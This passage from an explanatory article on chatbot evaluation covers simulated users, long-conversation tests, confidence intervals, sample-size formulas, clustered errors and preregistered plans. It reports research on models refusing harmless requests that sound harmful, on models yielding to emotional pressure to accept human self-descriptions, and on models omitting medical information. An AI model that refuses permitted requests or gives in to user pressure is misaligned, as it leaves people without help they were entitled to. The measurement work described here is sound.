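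Tests with simulated customers can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent that is good at getting information from vague customers gains nothing from that skill if simulated customers explain everything in their first message. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each used one agent for their main comparisons, so their results don't show how often this changes which agent ranks first.

Dou and colleagues tried to improve rankings by giving the simulator a profile of a particular person, with details such as knowledge of maths, message length and grammar. The correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. These figures come from only 27 groups of conversations for each task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also drew the profiles from the conversations they were trying to reproduce,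 which a developer would not have when testing a chatbot that nobody has used yet.

No simulator can match every individual, because people differ. When two people discussed the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of pairs. In 35% of pairs working on maths, only one person reached the right answer. It makes more sense to compare groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds.

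### Tests of long conversations

Automation makes it practical to test many long conversations, and models often do worse in them than in short ones. In Laban and Hayashi's study, performance fell by 39% when a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit. Rewording explained little of the drop, because models that received the same pieces in a single message did almost as well as with the original instructions. When the pieces came gradually, models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then stick to their first attempt after the user supplied the details.

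Ye and colleagues used much longer conversations, of 12 to 76 turns, all in Chinese. They first identified six recurring problems in conversations where a large Chinese chatbot had failed, such as forgetting an early remark or using a price that the user had since changed. They then wrote 209 conversations to test for these problems, adding unrelated topics to make the important information harder to find.

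The models had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered early remarks well but scored only 53.8% at keeping track of revised information, compared with 90.0% for Grok 4.5. After a price changed several times, Gemini reported an outdated one. Its earlier replies still contained the old prices. When Ye and colleagues removed models' earlier replies, such mistakes became less common, which fits Laban and Hayashi's explanation. But the models also became more likely to forget early remarks, so a developer can't solve both problems by deleting old replies.

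The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so GPT-5.5's score of 41.1% doesn't measure how often it succeeds in ordinary long conversations. They also didn't set out to compare each conversation with a short version of the same task, so the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

Some problems develop only because the user keeps pushing. In CoMPASS, Gemini 3 Flash's scores for accepting human descriptions of itself, on a scale of 0 to 3, rose by about a third of a point per turn under combined emotional pressure, while the two Claude models' scores hardly changed. The simulated user could stop early if the chatbot clearly refused to go along, and most conversations ended before the 12-turn limit. The last turns therefore come disproportionately from conversations where the chatbot hadn't refused, so an average of only those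 turns would make chatbots look worse than they are. Singh and colleagues also calculated the change within each conversation, which avoids mixing different conversations.

More turns can also help. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. They scripted the user's action in each turn, such as explaining the purpose or complaining about a refusal, and had a language model supply only the wording. Scripting the actions makes conversations easier to compare than if the simulated user could do anything. Most people who checked the messages found 82% of them natural.

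GPT-5.4 supplied 31.4% of the harmless information on a checklist in its first reply. It had supplied 65.4% by the end of conversations in which the user later explained the purpose, compared with 63.2% when the user gave the purpose at the start. Thirteen of the 14 models did better over several turns than with a full explanation at the start. But a conversation's score counts every item that appears in any reply, so a model that replies several times has more chances to supply each item. GPT-5.4 still reached 42.8% when the user only complained, reworded the request or made neutral remarks, so extra replies alone account for some of the gain.

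## How many conversations are enough

An evaluator who draws conversations at random and scores each one correctly can still get a misleading result by luck. In an earlier example, three good conversations out of three made a reader 98.5% sure that a chatbot was strong, but only because every chatbot in that example succeeded either 20% or 80% of the time. A real chatbot can have any success rate, and one that succeeds half the time will produce three good conversations in a row one time in eight.

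If the true success rate is p, the chance of three successes is p³, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.29. Rates below 29% are therefore hard to reconcile with the result, but every rate from 29% to 100% remains plausible. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if evaluators drew many new random samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

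### Calculating the interval

For larger samples, evaluators usually take the share of successes in the sample, p̂, and calculate

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is roughly how far the success rate p in a sample of n conversations tends to be from the true rate. With 160 successes in 200 conversations, the standard error is 2.8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

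The formula breaks down for small samples. After three successes in three conversations, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the chatbot could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or Wilson's formula,

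$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For three successes out of three, Wilson's interval for the success rate starts at 44%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious, starts at 29%. Both intervals include 50%, so a chatbot that fails half the time could plausibly have produced the three conversations.

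Another common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the original one and measures how much they vary. If the original contains only three good conversations, every new sample will also contain only good conversations, and the method will wrongly suggest certainty. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15.

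### When nothing goes wrong

Someone checking for a serious fault may find none at all. If the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an evaluator sees no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a chatbot with a million daily conversations. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

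### Was 97 to 60 luck?

When Vinyals and Le compared their chatbot with Cleverbot, the judges picked a winner on 157 of the 200 questions. The new model won 97 of these, or 62%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 54% to 69%. Two equally good chatbots would produce a gap at least this large only about four times in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The 62% excludes the 43 questions where the judges tied the chatbots or disagreed, and the new model's share falls to 48.5% when those are included.

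The interval covers only questions like the ones Vinyals and Le chose. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used the same 200 questions to compare later chatbots with Vinyals and Le's published answers. BlenderBot, which was five years newer, did slightly worse than the 2015 model, though the difference could have been chance. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that the 2015 model may have fitted this set of questions unusually well. They add that single questions may be unfair to BlenderBot, which was built for longer conversations.

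An interval also depends on which sources of chance variation the evaluator includes. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator can estimate the first precisely by running the same questions many times, but an estimate of the second also depends on which questions are in the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that some published intervals cover only the variation between reruns. OpenAI's system cards use such intervals, which OpenAI notes can be "overly tight".

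### Choosing the number

To estimate a success rate to within a margin d, the evaluator can turn the first formula around:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The required sample size is largest when p is 50%. For a margin of 5 points, it is 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or 385 conversations after rounding up. This number hardly depends on how many conversations the chatbot has had, so a random sample of 385 is about as good for ten million conversations as for 20,000.

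Comparing two chatbots takes more conversations because both rates are uncertain. The evaluator must also decide how large a chance of missing a real difference is acceptable. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two chatbots with success rates p_A and p_B, each tested on its own random sample,

$$n\text{ per system}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

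Telling a system that scores 80% from one that scores 85% takes roughly 900 conversations per system, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Aim | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points | 97 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 points | 385 |
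| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 2 points | 2,401 |
| Tell 80% from 90% | About 200 per system |
| Tell 80% from 85% | About 900 per system |
| Tell 80% from 82% | About 6,000 per system |

Halving the margin, or the difference to detect, takes about four times as many conversations.

Many older studies were too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference, all based on people's ratings of machine-written text. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, usually couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

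Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A study with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 people would detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer B, so every study of that size that finds a significant preference for B overstates it. If researchers publish only significant results, readers of these small studies will never see a figure as low as the true 65%.

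### Turns from the same conversation

A log of 100 conversations, each with seven chatbot replies, contains 700 replies, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence. If the chatbot misunderstands the user at the start, several later replies may be bad for the same reason. A confusing user or a difficult subject can also affect the whole conversation.

Let m be the number of replies per conversation and ρ the correlation between the scores of two replies from the same conversation. The effective sample size is then

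$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If ρ is 0.3, the 700 replies carry as much information as 700/(1 + 6 × 0.3), or 250, independent ones. Making the conversations longer adds little information, because each one is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent replies, or about 3.3 here, however long it gets. If the 700 replies came from ten conversations of 70 replies each, they would be equivalent to only about 32 independent replies.

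Miller shows how large this effect can be in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. Evaluators make this correction by calculating a clustered standard error, which includes the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean for every pair of replies in the same conversation.

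*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked such calculations against real results from a maths test whose problems are variations on templates. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. Evaluators who ignored the templates would have calculated 95% intervals that contained the true score only 51% of the time. The simple formula underestimated the growth in error by 13% to 21%, mainly because Qiu had drawn from a limited pool of templates. A version that accounted for the limited pool was almost exactly right.

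The correction is hard to calculate from a few conversations, because it is hard to estimate from so few how much conversations differ. Qiu solves this by estimating ρ from earlier results. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually collect more conversations instead of longer ones, unless the aim is to study long conversations.

### Getting more out of each prompt

An evaluator can reduce the error by giving two systems the same prompts. Hard prompts tend to lower both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less. If the scores on one prompt have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation r, the standard error of the average difference is

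$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}}.$$

Suppose system A succeeds on 340 of 400 prompts and system B on 320, a difference of 5 points. If each had its own 400 prompts, the interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so B might be just as good. If they shared the same 400 prompts, and A alone succeeded on 40 of them and B alone on 20, the interval would run from 1.2 to 8.8 points. The difference would also be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, which uses only the 60 prompts on which the results differ. The test statistic is (40 − 20)²/60 = 6.7, above the threshold of 3.84. With this much agreement between the systems, an evaluator could detect a 5-point difference with about 460 shared prompts instead of 900 separate ones for each system.

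Live conversations soon diverge, but both chatbots can still have users with the same goals and opening messages.

Running each prompt several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can detect differences as small as 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Further repeats would add little, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making a model's word choice less random to get steadier scores, since this changes the system being tested and can increase the error.

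Some prompts reveal more than others. Almost any reply suits a user who has just typed "ok", so ratings of that reply can hardly separate two chatbots. Sedoc and Ungar looked for informative prompts using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the usefulness of exam questions together. Three people compared two chatbots' replies to each prompt, which gave a score from −3 to 3. The probability of a score of at least c on prompt j is

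$$P(\text{score}\ge c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(\theta-b_{jc})}},$$

where θ is the difference in ability between the chatbots, b is the difference at which that score becomes an even chance, and α measures how sharply the prompt separates the chatbots.

Researchers chose prompts using 19 comparisons and tested them on a 20th. The best 100 prompts gave as small a standard error as all 200, while a random 100 gave a larger one. Strong chatbots also needed different prompts from weak ones. A team that wants to know which chatbot is better can halve its rating costs with this method. But the chosen prompts are no longer a fair sample of what users type, so the share of prompts a chatbot wins can't be used to estimate the share of users who would prefer it.

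When a language model judges the conversations, the number of human labels may matter more than the number of conversations. Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 conversations. People then label a random 100 of them, and the judge has passed 11 that people fail and failed 3 that people pass. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70%. Its interval runs from about 63% to 77% because the correction relies on only 100 labels. Arawjo recommends this kind of correction, called prediction-powered inference, and shows that without it, a judge in "substantial agreement" with people can still produce a false finding.

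### Many comparisons and false winners

A test with a 5% threshold finds a difference between two equally good chatbots one time in 20, so an evaluator who makes many comparisons will probably find some false winners. If an evaluator compared two equally good chatbots on the 21 qualities that Finch and Choi counted, and the scores on each quality were independent of the others, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 66% (1 − 0.95²¹). Comparing many chatbots has the same effect. Ten equally good chatbots form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs will seem to differ.

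The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, each needs a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large between equally good chatbots) below 0.0024. This takes nearly twice as many conversations for the same power, so naming one main measure in advance and treating the others as suggestions for later tests is often better. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for such corrections, reanalyses a public ranking of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

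Evaluators also make repeated comparisons when they check the results as they come in. If they test for significance after every 100 conversations, up to 1,000, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false winner rises from 5% to about 19%.

### How often evaluators report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 that introduced tests for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% chose at least some of their questions at random.

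Tests are still poorly documented. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results from 635 tests. For the median test, they found only 10.7% of the details they looked for. No test had a link to a plan registered in advance, though some plans may exist without a link in the databases they used. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5%. Chance may explain some of these gaps, but so could differences in how the organisations ran the tests, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover.

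### Writing the plan first

Card and colleagues advise researchers to write an analysis plan before they collect any ratings. The plan should be finished before anyone reads a conversation, because even a few transcripts can suggest which measure will look good. A hotel chain comparing two versions of its chatbot might write:

- Population: all conversations in English that guests start in May, with a program assigning each guest to a version at random.
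- Measure: the share of conversations after which the booking database matches the guest's request.
- Number: 910 randomly drawn conversations per version, from different guests, to detect a difference between 80% and 85%.
- Stopping rule: no comparison of the versions until all 1,820 have a score.
- Exclusions: only conversations in which the guest never typed anything. Crashes and empty replies count as failures.

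Evaluators can publish the plan or deposit it with a service that records the date. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) explains that fixed criteria are especially important for language models, because most criteria are written in ordinary language, which is easy to reword. The researchers' locked file contained their predictions, the exact prompts, the criteria for passing each stage and the programs for judging replies.

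In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried out their method on 14 existing models and, on 25 March 2026, registered a plan that fixed the data, settings, measures and exclusion rules. They then tested six models that came out later, so they couldn't have chosen the plan to suit those models' results.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, but readers need to know what changed. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table of such changes. The plan was to exclude empty replies and average the scores for each scenario. Instead, the researchers analysed individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a score of 4, well above the 0.5 threshold for a harmful result. Under the original plan, five of the six models significantly exceeded the threshold, but GPT-5.2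 did not (p = 0.08). An empty reply doesn't help a patient, so counting it as a failure may be sensible. Because the researchers published both analyses, readers can decide for themselves.

### Reading somebody else's claim

A reader who comes across a claim about a chatbot's quality can ask:

1. Which conversations does the figure describe, and who chose them? If the developer doesn't explain this, the conversations may be hand-picked.
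2. How many separate conversations were there? "10,000 rated replies" may come from only a few hundred users.
3. How large is the margin of error? For a percentage from a random sample, it is at most about 1/√n. If 60% of 50 people preferred a chatbot, the margin is 14 points, and the true figure could be below half.
4. What do the error bars mean? According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI developers who show error bars mostly use standard errors. The reader has to double these to get a rough 95% interval, and should check whether they cover new questions or only reruns.
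5. Did both systems face the same prompts, raters and simulated users, at about the same time?
6. How many systems, versions and measures did the evaluator try? One significant result out of 20 is what chance would produce.
7. How many conversations did the evaluator start, and how many did they score? The missing ones may be the failures.
8. Did the evaluator publish a dated plan, and does the result use the measure named in it?
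9. Would a user notice the difference? With 100,000 conversations per system, a gap of half a point can be significant and still make no practical difference.
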